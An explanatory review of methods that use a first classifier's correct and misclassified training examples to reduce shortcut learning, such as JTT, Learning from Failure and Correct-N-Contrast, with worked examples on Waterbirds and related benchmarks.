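# Using correctly and incorrectly classified examples to remove shortcuts from a classifier's representations

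## What a classifier's mistakes reveal about the features it uses

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Its makers train a neural network on many labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the network should use. If nearly every picture of a gull has the sea in it, a network can score well by detecting sea, and it will then fail on a gull in a car park. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also lists the names spurious correlations, confounders, and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's face.

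One family of remedies starts from the pictures that the network gets wrong. A bird classifier that relies on the sea in the background fails on gulls in car parks and sparrows at the beach, so its mistakes are evidence of the shortcut, even if nobody suspected it. These methods aim to use those mistakes to train a classifier that relies on the bird.

### Birds and backgrounds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake background and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between water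 and forest backgrounds. A network trained in the usual way had a test accuracy of 97.3% when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%.

The pasting is artificial, but the failure also occurs in ordinary photographs. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a jay that a classifier labelled a little blue heron. The paper's explanation method identified "wetland habitat" as an influence on the prediction, and most of the little blue herons in the training data stand in wetlands.

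In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut feature because it correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, which define the class and stay predictive when the background changes. Which features are core depends on the task, so the data alone are not enough to identify them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that someone sorting the same pictures by habitat would treat the background as relevant and the bird as a distraction.

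A group is all the examples that share one class and one value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups, where the shortcut predicts the wrong class. Group labels record each image's background. Worst-group accuracy, the 60.0% above, is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples. The loss on one example grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Because the loss is averaged, a rule that works for 95% of the examples removes most of it.

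Most of the network's layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called the representation. A final classification layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. A remedy can therefore either change the representation so that it contains less information about the background, or keep the representation and change the final layer's weights.

### Training with group labels

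If somebody has recorded the background of every training image, there is a direct fix. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over all examples with the average over the group that is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, n_g the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ the loss on image x_i with label y_i. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images and the largest about 3,500, but the objective equals the smallest group's average loss whenever that loss is the highest of any group's.

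A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss near zero in all groups and leaves group DRO with no high-loss group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning a penalty on large weights or an early stop to training. With regularisation and tuned settings, it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training tuned over the same range.

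Group DRO needs annotated training examples, and somebody has to know what to annotate. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) observes that, for toxicity classification, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Other kinds of annotation also take time. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which uses Waterbirds as a test, one person spent a little over four hours marking where the bird is in 287 images. Methods that learn from mistakes try to do without such labels on the training set, and they are usually judged by how close they come to group DRO's performance.

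### The benchmarks

Five datasets recur in this literature.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. By the proportions in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023), 73% are landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land.
- CelebA is a set of 162,770 celebrity faces for training, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the shortcut, and it is a lopsided one: dark-haired people divide about evenly into women and men, while nearly all the blond people are women. Blond men number 1,387, under 1%.
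- Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits with artificial colours. In the two-class version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), red or green predicts the label better than the digit does. Other papers use five or ten digits with a colour for each, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence are the shortcut, because they turn up often in contradictions. The smallest of its six groups, entailments that contain a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.
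- CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must sort into toxic and non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of any of eight demographic identities. Crossing these with the two classes gives 16 groups, which overlap, since one comment can mention several identities.

Benchmarks for shortcut removal do not all test for shortcuts equally well. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) measured how much of each task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups to discourage the shortcut, then took the logarithm of how much more probable the second model makes the correct labels in the worst test group. The scores were 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments, 0.80 for coloured MNIST and −0.15 for MultiNLI. Since discouraging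 the shortcut did not help on MultiNLI, a gain there is weak evidence that a method has removed a shortcut. Even a gain on Waterbirds may not carry over to other datasets, as the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

### A thousand images

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 95% of each class has the matching background. (The real dataset is far less balanced between the classes, which adds complications.) A model that uses only the background, and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, classifies 950 images correctly and 50 incorrectly.

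| True class | Predicted waterbird | Predicted landbird |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475, all on water | 25, all on land |
| Landbird | 25, all on water | 475, all on land |

Each cell contains exactly one complete group. The two cells of wrong answers are the two minority groups, so average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. Someone who had never thought about backgrounds could recover all four groups from the class labels and the predictions, which are already available.

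A real model's errors separate the two groups less cleanly. Suppose this model learns a little about the bird, so that it gets 40% of the minority images right, and also misclassifies 2% of the majority images. It then gets 30 of the 50 minority images and 19 of the 950 majority images wrong. The error set, meaning all the training examples that the model misclassifies, has 49 images. Its precision, the share of the error set that is minority, is 30/49, or 61%. Its recall, the share of the minority images that are in the error set, is 30/50, or 60%.

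Average accuracy has risen only from 95% to 95.1%, too little to show that the model has changed. The error set is still a strong signal, because minority images are twelve times as common in it as in the full dataset. The correctly classified set is much purer, with only 20 of its 951 images (2%) coming from minority groups.

A real error set can contain many more majority-group examples than this one. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, training accuracy was 86.2% on average and 7.1% in the worst group. The worst-group accuracy is close to that of a classifier that uses only the background. But the model got 13.8% of the training images wrong, and minority groups make up only about 5% of those images, so nearly two thirds of its errors, at minimum, must have been birds on their usual background.

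### From errors to features

In the waterbird row of the table, the 475 images that the model classifies correctly and the 25 it misclassifies all contain a waterbird, but their backgrounds differ. The approach depends on this comparison. It treats features shared by the correctly and incorrectly classified examples of a class as candidate core features, and features that differ between them as candidate shortcuts.

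The columns also show which feature the classifier uses. The images in the "predicted waterbird" column all contain water, but the birds belong to different classes. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for features shared by examples of different classes that receive the same prediction.

The row comparison can work without anyone naming the shortcut, and a simplified version of the linear-model analysis in *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) shows why. Suppose one number in the representation is the sum of a core part c and a shortcut part, which is +w when the background matches the class and −w when it does not. Correctly classified waterbirds then average about c + w, and misclassified ones about c − w. Subtracting the first average from the second cancels c and leaves about −2w, which depends only on the shortcut.

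With the impure error set of 49 images, the same subtraction gives about −1.2w, which is weaker but has the same sign. However, c cancels only if it is about equal on both sides. If the misclassified waterbirds are also small or blurred, they differ from the others partly in the core feature itself, and a method that suppresses the difference will remove some information about the bird. The difference is therefore only a candidate shortcut.

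### What has to be true for this to work

The inference holds only if the model learns the shortcut before the core feature. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested when this happens by training a network to recognise digits on coloured MNIST, with 99% of the digits in their matching colour. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, it scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network whose training data had no such correlation. They then trained a network to name the colour instead, with the digit as the possible shortcut. The correlation was just as strong, but accuracy barely changed, at 99.97% against 100% without the correlation. So a correlation becomes a harmful shortcut only when it is easier to learn than the real task. In the harmful case, the loss on matching examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on contradicting examples rose before it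 fell.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the usual explanation. Once the shortcut fits the majority examples confidently, their loss flattens out and changes the parameters little, so training does little to teach the network core features. The network then overfits the remaining minority examples, which are no longer errors once memorised. The fully trained Waterbirds network with 60.0% worst-group test accuracy had 100% training accuracy in every group, so it made no training errors even though it still relied on the shortcut.

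Recent theoretical work has begun to explain these observations. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network trained to predict whether two input bits differ, which neither bit reveals alone. A third bit agrees with the label most of the time. They prove that the network learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. As the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority of examples, where the third bit is right, and to 0 on the minority, where it is wrong. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the third bit were absent. Their proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. *Mitigating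 Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar ordering for early training in a simplified model, provided the shortcut is common and strong enough relative to the core feature.

This evidence is decent support when the shortcut is simple and frequent, such as colour or background. It gives no reason to expect the same learning order when the shortcut is as hard to learn as the class, and in that case the errors may have nothing to do with the shortcut.

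The inference also needs some training examples to contradict the shortcut. If all 500 waterbirds were on water and all 500 landbirds were on land, a classifier that used only the background would make no mistakes, and nothing in the data would favour the bird over the background. The correlation would still be spurious, since the survey's definition allows for perfect ones, but mistakes on the training set could not expose it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it where the two conflict. In Waterbirds, the conflicting examples include only 56 waterbirds on land.

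### Three uses of the split

Every method in this family starts with a first model, but the methods differ in how they use its correct and incorrect predictions. The simplest approach, used in Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, is to turn them into weights for training a second model, so that mistakes count more on the examples the first model found hard.

The split can also supply pairs of examples for training. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), the second model learns similar representations for examples in the same row of the table but different columns, and dissimilar ones for examples in the same column but different rows.

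Another approach is to keep the trained network and correct it. Zheng and colleagues' NeuronTune compares correctly and incorrectly classified examples of each class to find the parts of the representation suspected of encoding shortcuts. It then sets those parts to zero and retrains only the final layer.

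## Finding the misclassified examples and giving them more weight

However a method uses the split, it first needs a model that makes informative mistakes. A network that has memorised its training data, like the fully trained Waterbirds network, has an empty error set, which can't guide the training of a second model. This problem is common. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the uncorrected classifiers often had perfect training accuracy on the minority groups, yet in several cases their worst-group accuracy on unseen data was below 10%.

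Researchers therefore hold the first model back, so that it learns the shortcut but not the exceptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that a suitable moment exists in its simplified two-class model. Write α for the share of examples in the majority groups, and β_s and β_c for the strengths of the shortcut and core features. If

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

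then there is a period at the start of training when the expected loss is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority examples. A model that gives each of two classes a probability of 50% has a loss of exactly log 2. During this period, then, the first model gets the majority right and the minority wrong, and its error set is perfect. When 95% of examples are in the majority, the shortcut has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 60%, it has to be five times as strong. The theorem does not say how long the period lasts, and it describes an average over random starting weights rather than any one network.

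### Just Train Twice

The simplest way to use this period is to stop early. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, has four steps.

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way for T epochs, meaning passes through the data.
2. Collect this model's error set, E.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set in the ordinary way.

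The second model therefore minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on both text datasets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO (uses group labels) |
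|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points, with the largest loss, 7.6 points, on CelebA. Group DRO lost only 2.7 points there and also did better on the worst group. Much of JTT's loss on CelebA therefore comes from its crude choice of examples, not from an unavoidable tradeoff between robustness and average accuracy.

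Ordinary training scores 72.6% on Waterbirds here, compared with 60.0% in the experiment described earlier. This is probably because Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. JTT depends on those labels. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), it did not improve on ordinary training when tuned by overall accuracy, except on MNIST.

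### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues then used the training set's group labels, which JTT does not use, to check which groups the examples in the error set came from. On Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds on land. The error set contained 87.5% of this group's examples, but they made up only 19.1% of the error set. The researchers also calculated each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. These ratios and the group sizes are enough to estimate the group makeup of the error set and of the second model's training data.

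| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set (estimate) | Copies after upweighting by 100 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 14,500 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 3,900 |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. This first model is also a poor detector of minority examples, since it missed nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water.

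The last column shows why JTT works anyway. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, against under 2% of the birds on land, so the background almost determines the class. After upweighting, waterbirds make up about 67% of the birds on water and 56% of the birds on land. The background is now nearly useless for telling the classes apart, so the second model has to rely on features of the bird.

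When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They attribute the drop to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and the second model benefits from seeing more of them on any background. The estimates above also suggest that, without extra copies of these images, the water scenes would contain about 7,000 landbirds and 1,060 waterbirds. Water would then predict "landbird", and the second model could learn the old shortcut in reverse.

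In another test, they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced the majority-group images with random majority-group images without keeping the balance between waterbirds and landbirds. The mix of groups in the error set therefore matters much more than which individual images are in it, at least when the method only upweights the set.

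A more precise error set is not always better. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly the minority examples, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT on both. Giving all minority examples the same weight leaves the classes imbalanced. Group labels are more useful when each group gets its own weight.

The other datasets fit this account. On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it. Roughly three quarters of the set were blond women, another majority group from a rare class. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were at most 0.09 times as common. The first model had mostly learned to predict "non-toxic", so its errors identify a class and give almost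 no information about the shortcut. JTT's gain there therefore probably comes from balancing the classes. Liu and colleagues report that simple class balancing matches group DRO on this dataset.

On MultiNLI, the group most overrepresented among the errors was neutral pairs with a negation, which were only 2.2 times as common there as in the training data. JTT also closed the smallest share of the gap on this dataset.

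### When to stop

The error set depends on when the first model stops training. Liu and colleagues varied this stopping time, T, between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, and the second model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. If training stops too soon, the first model gets many examples wrong merely because it has learned little, but if training runs too long, it begins to memorise the exceptions.

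The best T is 60 epochs on Waterbirds and one epoch on CelebA, but the CelebA training set is 34 times as large. Counting repeats, the network trains on about 288,000 images in 60 epochs of Waterbirds and about 163,000 in one epoch of CelebA, so the first models on the two datasets had similar amounts of training.

The right time to stop training the first model also depends on the dataset. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) stopped after one epoch on coloured MNIST with 5% minority examples, because after ten epochs the first models had learned the digits and reached about 90% test accuracy. Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in which each class usually comes with one type of distortion, such as fog or snow. When only 0.5% or 1% of its examples were exceptions, the first model still relied on the distortion after 160 epochs. A stopping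 time that works on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the next, and someone without group labels cannot easily tell when the first model has trained for too long.

Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a second restraint. It makes single images harder for the network to fit, so the exceptions stay misclassified for longer. The JTT models for Waterbirds used a penalty 10,000 times as strong as the one that worked best for ordinary training, and a learning rate 100 times lower. However, weight decay also restrains the learning of core features, and its strength is one more setting to tune.

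The first model can also train on only part of the data, so that it cannot memorise the rest. *Echoes* (2023) tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset of composite car pictures. Training on 20% of the images lowered accuracy on test images that matched the shortcut by less than 8%. A shortcut is common by definition, so a small sample is enough to learn it.

JTT computes its error set once. Recomputing the set every few epochs from the second model's errors made the results worse.

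### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, the earlier method of Nam and colleagues, trains the two models at the same time and uses a loss function that discourages the first from learning the exceptions, so it doesn't need a stopping point.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Nam and colleagues replace it with generalised cross-entropy:

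$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^q \, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

The setting q lies between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0. The second formula shows that each example's cross-entropy gradient, which determines how the example changes the parameters, is multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues used, this factor is 0.96 for an example whose true class has a probability of 0.95, and 0.12 for one whose true class has a probability of 0.05.

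Suppose a first model has learned to classify images by their background, and it gives the true class a probability p of 0.95 on 95 majority images and 0.05 on 5 minority images. Under cross-entropy, each image pushes up the output for its true class with a strength of 1 − p. The total is 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 for the majority images and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 for the minority images. The two groups have equal influence, which is why an ordinary network eventually learns the minority images too. Generalised cross-entropy changes the totals to about 4.6 and 0.6, which gives the majority about eight times the influence, so the first model can go on using the background.

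The second model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example x has a weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x) + \mathrm{CE}_D(x)}$$

Here CE_B is the first model's cross-entropy on the example and CE_D is the second model's. Early in training, the second model might give the true class a probability of 0.5. A majority image whose true class gets a probability of 0.95 from the first model then has a weight of about 0.07, while a minority image whose true class gets 0.05 has a weight of about 0.81. Unlike JTT, the method needs no cut-off between right and wrong answers, because an example on which the first model is unsure gets an intermediate weight.

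Nam and colleagues tested the method on a ten-digit version of coloured MNIST. The table gives accuracy on test images in which digit and colour are unrelated.

| Minority share of training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 41.4%. On CelebA hair colour, accuracy on the minority groups rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

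The gain came from training the first model with generalised cross-entropy. When Nam and colleagues used plain cross-entropy instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy on coloured MNIST with 1% minority images was 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. According to the learning curves, the first model trained with plain cross-entropy classified about half of the minority images correctly, so its losses no longer separated them from the rest. With generalised cross-entropy, its accuracy on them was close to random guessing.

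Liu and colleagues tuned JTT and Learning from Failure in the same way and found that JTT had higher worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, including Waterbirds (86.7% vs. 78.0%) and CivilComments (69.3% vs. 58.8%). An advantage of Learning from Failure is that its first model can train for as long as its second, but the weights it gives examples are less stable than you would expect from the formula.

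Nam and colleagues had to smooth the losses with a moving average before calculating the weights. In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) point out that the method also divides each loss by the largest loss in its class, and they argue that these fixes distort the weights. Oddly, the formula also shrinks the relative gap between the weights as the second model learns. Once that model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on both kinds of image, the majority image's weight rises to 0.5 and the minority image's to 0.98. The minority image then has only about twice the majority image's weight, down from about twelve times at the start.

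Vandenhirtz and colleagues use a simpler weight, (1 − p_B)^q, where p_B is the first model's probability for the true class. It mirrors the factor in generalised cross-entropy and does not depend on the second model. With q = 0.7, the minority image would keep about eight times the majority image's weight throughout training. In their own architecture, this weight raised accuracy on coloured MNIST from 74.2% to 80.0% with 1% exceptions, and from 64.2% to 71.6% with 0.5%. However, the complete method did worse than Learning from Failure on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, scoring 35.2% against 39.4%.

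Their experiments also show that these methods can make a classifier worse. When 20% of the coloured MNIST images were exceptions, ordinary training scored 94.9% and Learning from Failure only 70.2%. With 10% exceptions, the scores were 91.2% and 82.0%. The simpler weight also scored lower than ordinary training in both cases. Vandenhirtz and colleagues think that colour is probably no longer easier to learn than the digit in these datasets, so the condition for learning from mistakes is not met. Using the method on a dataset with only a weak shortcut may therefore produce a worse classifier than ordinary training would.

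### Taking the exceptions out of the first model's training data

Generalised cross-entropy reduces the influence of the exceptions but does not remove it. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared Nam and colleagues' first model with one trained directly on the shortcut labels. Nam and colleagues' model had learned noticeably more about the real task, even though only 1% of the training images were exceptions. The weights it assigned to the images separated the exceptions from the rest less well, and the second model, which was trained with those weights, was less accurate as a result.

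In an experiment with known groups, Lee and colleagues removed some of the exceptions from the first model's training data but still trained the second model on everything. On coloured MNIST, the second model's accuracy was 58.5% with all the exceptions kept, 73.9% with 60% kept, and 81.6% with 20% kept. The majority images are necessary too, since accuracy fell back to 63.2% when the researchers kept 20% of the exceptions and also cut the majority images to 20%. Aggressive filtering may therefore remove too many majority images, and training the first model on a small sample carries the same risk.

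Without group labels, a method has to guess which images are the exceptions. Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, trains five preliminary models from different random starting weights. Each uses generalised cross-entropy and stops after 1,000 updates, compared with 50,000 in the main training. Learning from Failure's first model then trains only on the images whose true class gets a probability of 0.99 or more from at least three of the five models. The rest of Learning from Failure is unchanged and still weights all the images.

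The method uses five preliminary models because a shortcut such as gender has many visible signs. Heat maps on face images showed that one model focused on the lips and another on the hairstyle, so any single model would be wrong about some faces. The table gives accuracy on test sets without the shortcut, after training on data in which 1% of the examples are exceptions to it. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify faces by age, and the shortcut is gender. The shortcut is the animal's colour in Dogs & Cats and the place in BAR, a set of photographs of people in action.

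| Dataset | Learning from Failure | With one preliminary model | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 76.8% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| BFFHQ | 69.2% | 71.5% | 75.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 70.2% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

The vote also made the results vary less between runs. On Dogs & Cats, the standard deviation fell from 6.6 points with one preliminary model to 1.1 with five.

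The filter works better on simple shortcuts. On coloured MNIST it kept 99.96% of the majority images and only 1.4% of the exceptions. On BAR it kept 98.4% of the majority images and 51.4% of the exceptions, so the first model could still learn from about half of the exceptions. Of the four datasets, BAR had one of the weakest filters and the smallest gain.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* pursues the same aim without discarding any examples. After each epoch, it gives every example a weight of exp(−loss / median loss). An example with zero loss has a weight of 1 in the next epoch, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with five times the median has under 0.01. The first model therefore trains increasingly on examples that already have low loss. If the wrong examples have low loss at the start, the weighting will reinforce that error too.

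### Signals other than wrong answers

An error set records only whether the model classified each example correctly. If the model gives a waterbird on land a 0.55 probability of being a waterbird, the example counts as correct, even though waterbirds on water get 0.98. Clustering groups examples by how close their outputs or representations are, so it can separate a minority group that the model barely gets right.

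SPARE (2024) clusters a model's outputs after one or two epochs of training, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also exploits the way samples cluster. Clustering makes the most sense when the first model has started to get some exceptions right. Its weakness is that it doesn't explain what the examples in a cluster have in common. They may share a background, or they may share a pose or a species, which would be a core feature.

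Early clustering also requires choosing an epoch. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids this by using a fully trained model, even though its error set is empty. The method assumes that the network classifies majority images by a rule that many of them share, but has memorised each exception from its particular details. Blurring an image removes fine detail and leaves colours and coarse shapes, so it should change the prediction more often for exceptions than for majority images.

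On Waterbirds, blurring flipped the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images, 169 of them from the minority groups, which gives a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. By the estimates above, JTT's error set had a lower recall for the minority groups, about 49%, but a higher precision, about 46%. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and gave the four resulting sets equal weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

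This suggests that memorisation makes the exceptions hard to find from predictions, but that evidence of them remains. However, the result comes from a single run on one dataset, and Kumar tried only one strength of blur. The shortcut in Waterbirds is a large area of colour and texture, which survives blurring unusually well. A shortcut made of fine detail, such as a small watermark, might well give the opposite result.

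### Ranking examples by degree of shortcut

Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) object in *Sebra* that neither error sets nor clusters show how strongly each example exhibits a shortcut. This matters most when a dataset has several shortcuts. In UrbanCars, for example, a classifier must tell urban cars from country cars. Urban cars usually appear in a city with an object such as a fire hydrant beside them, and country cars usually appear in a rural scene with an animal. An image can match its class's usual background and object, only the background, only the object, or neither, and a split into correctly and incorrectly classified examples cannot distinguish all four cases.

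With ordinary training, accuracy on UrbanCars dropped by 15.3 points for cars with an unusual background and by 11.2 points for cars with an unusual object. JTT reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the drop for unusual objects to 13.3. The first model's errors mostly revealed its reliance on the background, and the second model shifted some of that reliance to the object.

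Sebra puts the examples of each class in order, from those with the most shortcut features to those with the fewest. It assumes that an example is easier to learn the more shortcut features it has, so the order in which a network learns the examples should give the ranking. In ordinary training that order is muddled, because the easy examples continue to influence the network after it has learned them. Sebra changes the training in two ways:

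- Once the probability of an example's true class passes a threshold, the example receives its rank and leaves the training set for good.
- Each remaining example has a weight of p^(1/β), where p is the probability of its true class and β is a setting.

The weight has the same form as the factor in generalised cross-entropy, with 1/β in place of q. The removal of learned examples is new. Once all the cars that match the background shortcut have been removed, the background no longer helps, so the network learns the next easiest feature. Examples that it has still not learned at the end are removed last.

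To check the ranking, Kappiyath and colleagues compared it with the order that the group labels imply: cars that match both shortcuts, then those that match only the stronger one, then only the weaker one, then neither. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary training scored 0.12. Most of the improvement came from removing learned examples, which raised the score to 0.79. Adding the weights raised it to 0.85. On a version of CelebA with age and gender as shortcuts for smiling, Sebra scored 0.69 and ordinary training 0.14.

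The ranking is based only on difficulty, so mislabelled and unusual pictures also rank among the hardest, alongside the examples with the fewest shortcut features.

With this ranking, the second model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on UrbanCars, compared with 33.3% for JTT, 35.6% for Learning from Failure and 75.7% for group DRO. Its accuracy on the training mix of groups was 92.5%, about five points lower than with ordinary training. Some of the gain over JTT may come from how Sebra trains its second model rather than from the ranking itself. Sebra uses the ranks to choose pairs of images for a contrastive loss, whereas JTT only changes how often each image appears.

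## Pairing correct and misclassified examples in a contrastive loss

Giving extra weight to a waterbird on land makes the second model more likely to classify it correctly, but the model can do so without learning what the bird shares with waterbirds on water. A contrastive loss addresses this directly, because it falls when the network gives the two images in some pairs similar representations and the two images in other pairs dissimilar ones. Sebra chooses its pairs by rank. Correct-N-Contrast, the earlier method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses them by comparing each image's class with the first model's prediction.

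Each comparison starts from a reference image, called the anchor. A positive is an image that should end up close to the anchor, and a negative is one that should end up far from it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three pictures from Waterbirds. The anchor is a waterbird on water, which the first model classifies correctly. The positive is a waterbird on land, which the first model mistakes for a landbird, and the negative is a landbird on water, which it mistakes for a waterbird. The anchor shares its kind of bird with the positive and its background with the negative, so a network that represents only the background will place the anchor closer to the negative.

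### Choosing the pairs

The procedure trains two models, one after the other.

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, with strong weight decay or few epochs. Save its prediction ŷ for every training image.
2. Start a second model with the same architecture.
3. Take an anchor with class y and saved prediction ŷ. Draw M positives at random from the images that have class y but a prediction other than ŷ.
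4. Draw N negatives at random from the images that have a class other than y but the same prediction ŷ.
5. Update the second model to reduce a mixture of the contrastive loss and the usual cross-entropy loss on these images. Then go on to the next anchor.

(In the paper's appendix, the pseudocode for building batches gives positives the rule for negatives. This is probably a misprint, since it would pull different classes together. The steps above follow the main algorithm.)

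If the first model uses only the background, these rules select the following candidates for each anchor in the imaginary training set of 1,000 images.

| Anchor | Candidate positives | Candidate negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 25 waterbirds on land | 25 landbirds on water |
| Waterbird on land | 475 waterbirds on water | 475 landbirds on land |
| Landbird on land | 25 landbirds on water | 25 waterbirds on land |
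| Landbird on water | 475 landbirds on land | 475 waterbirds on water |

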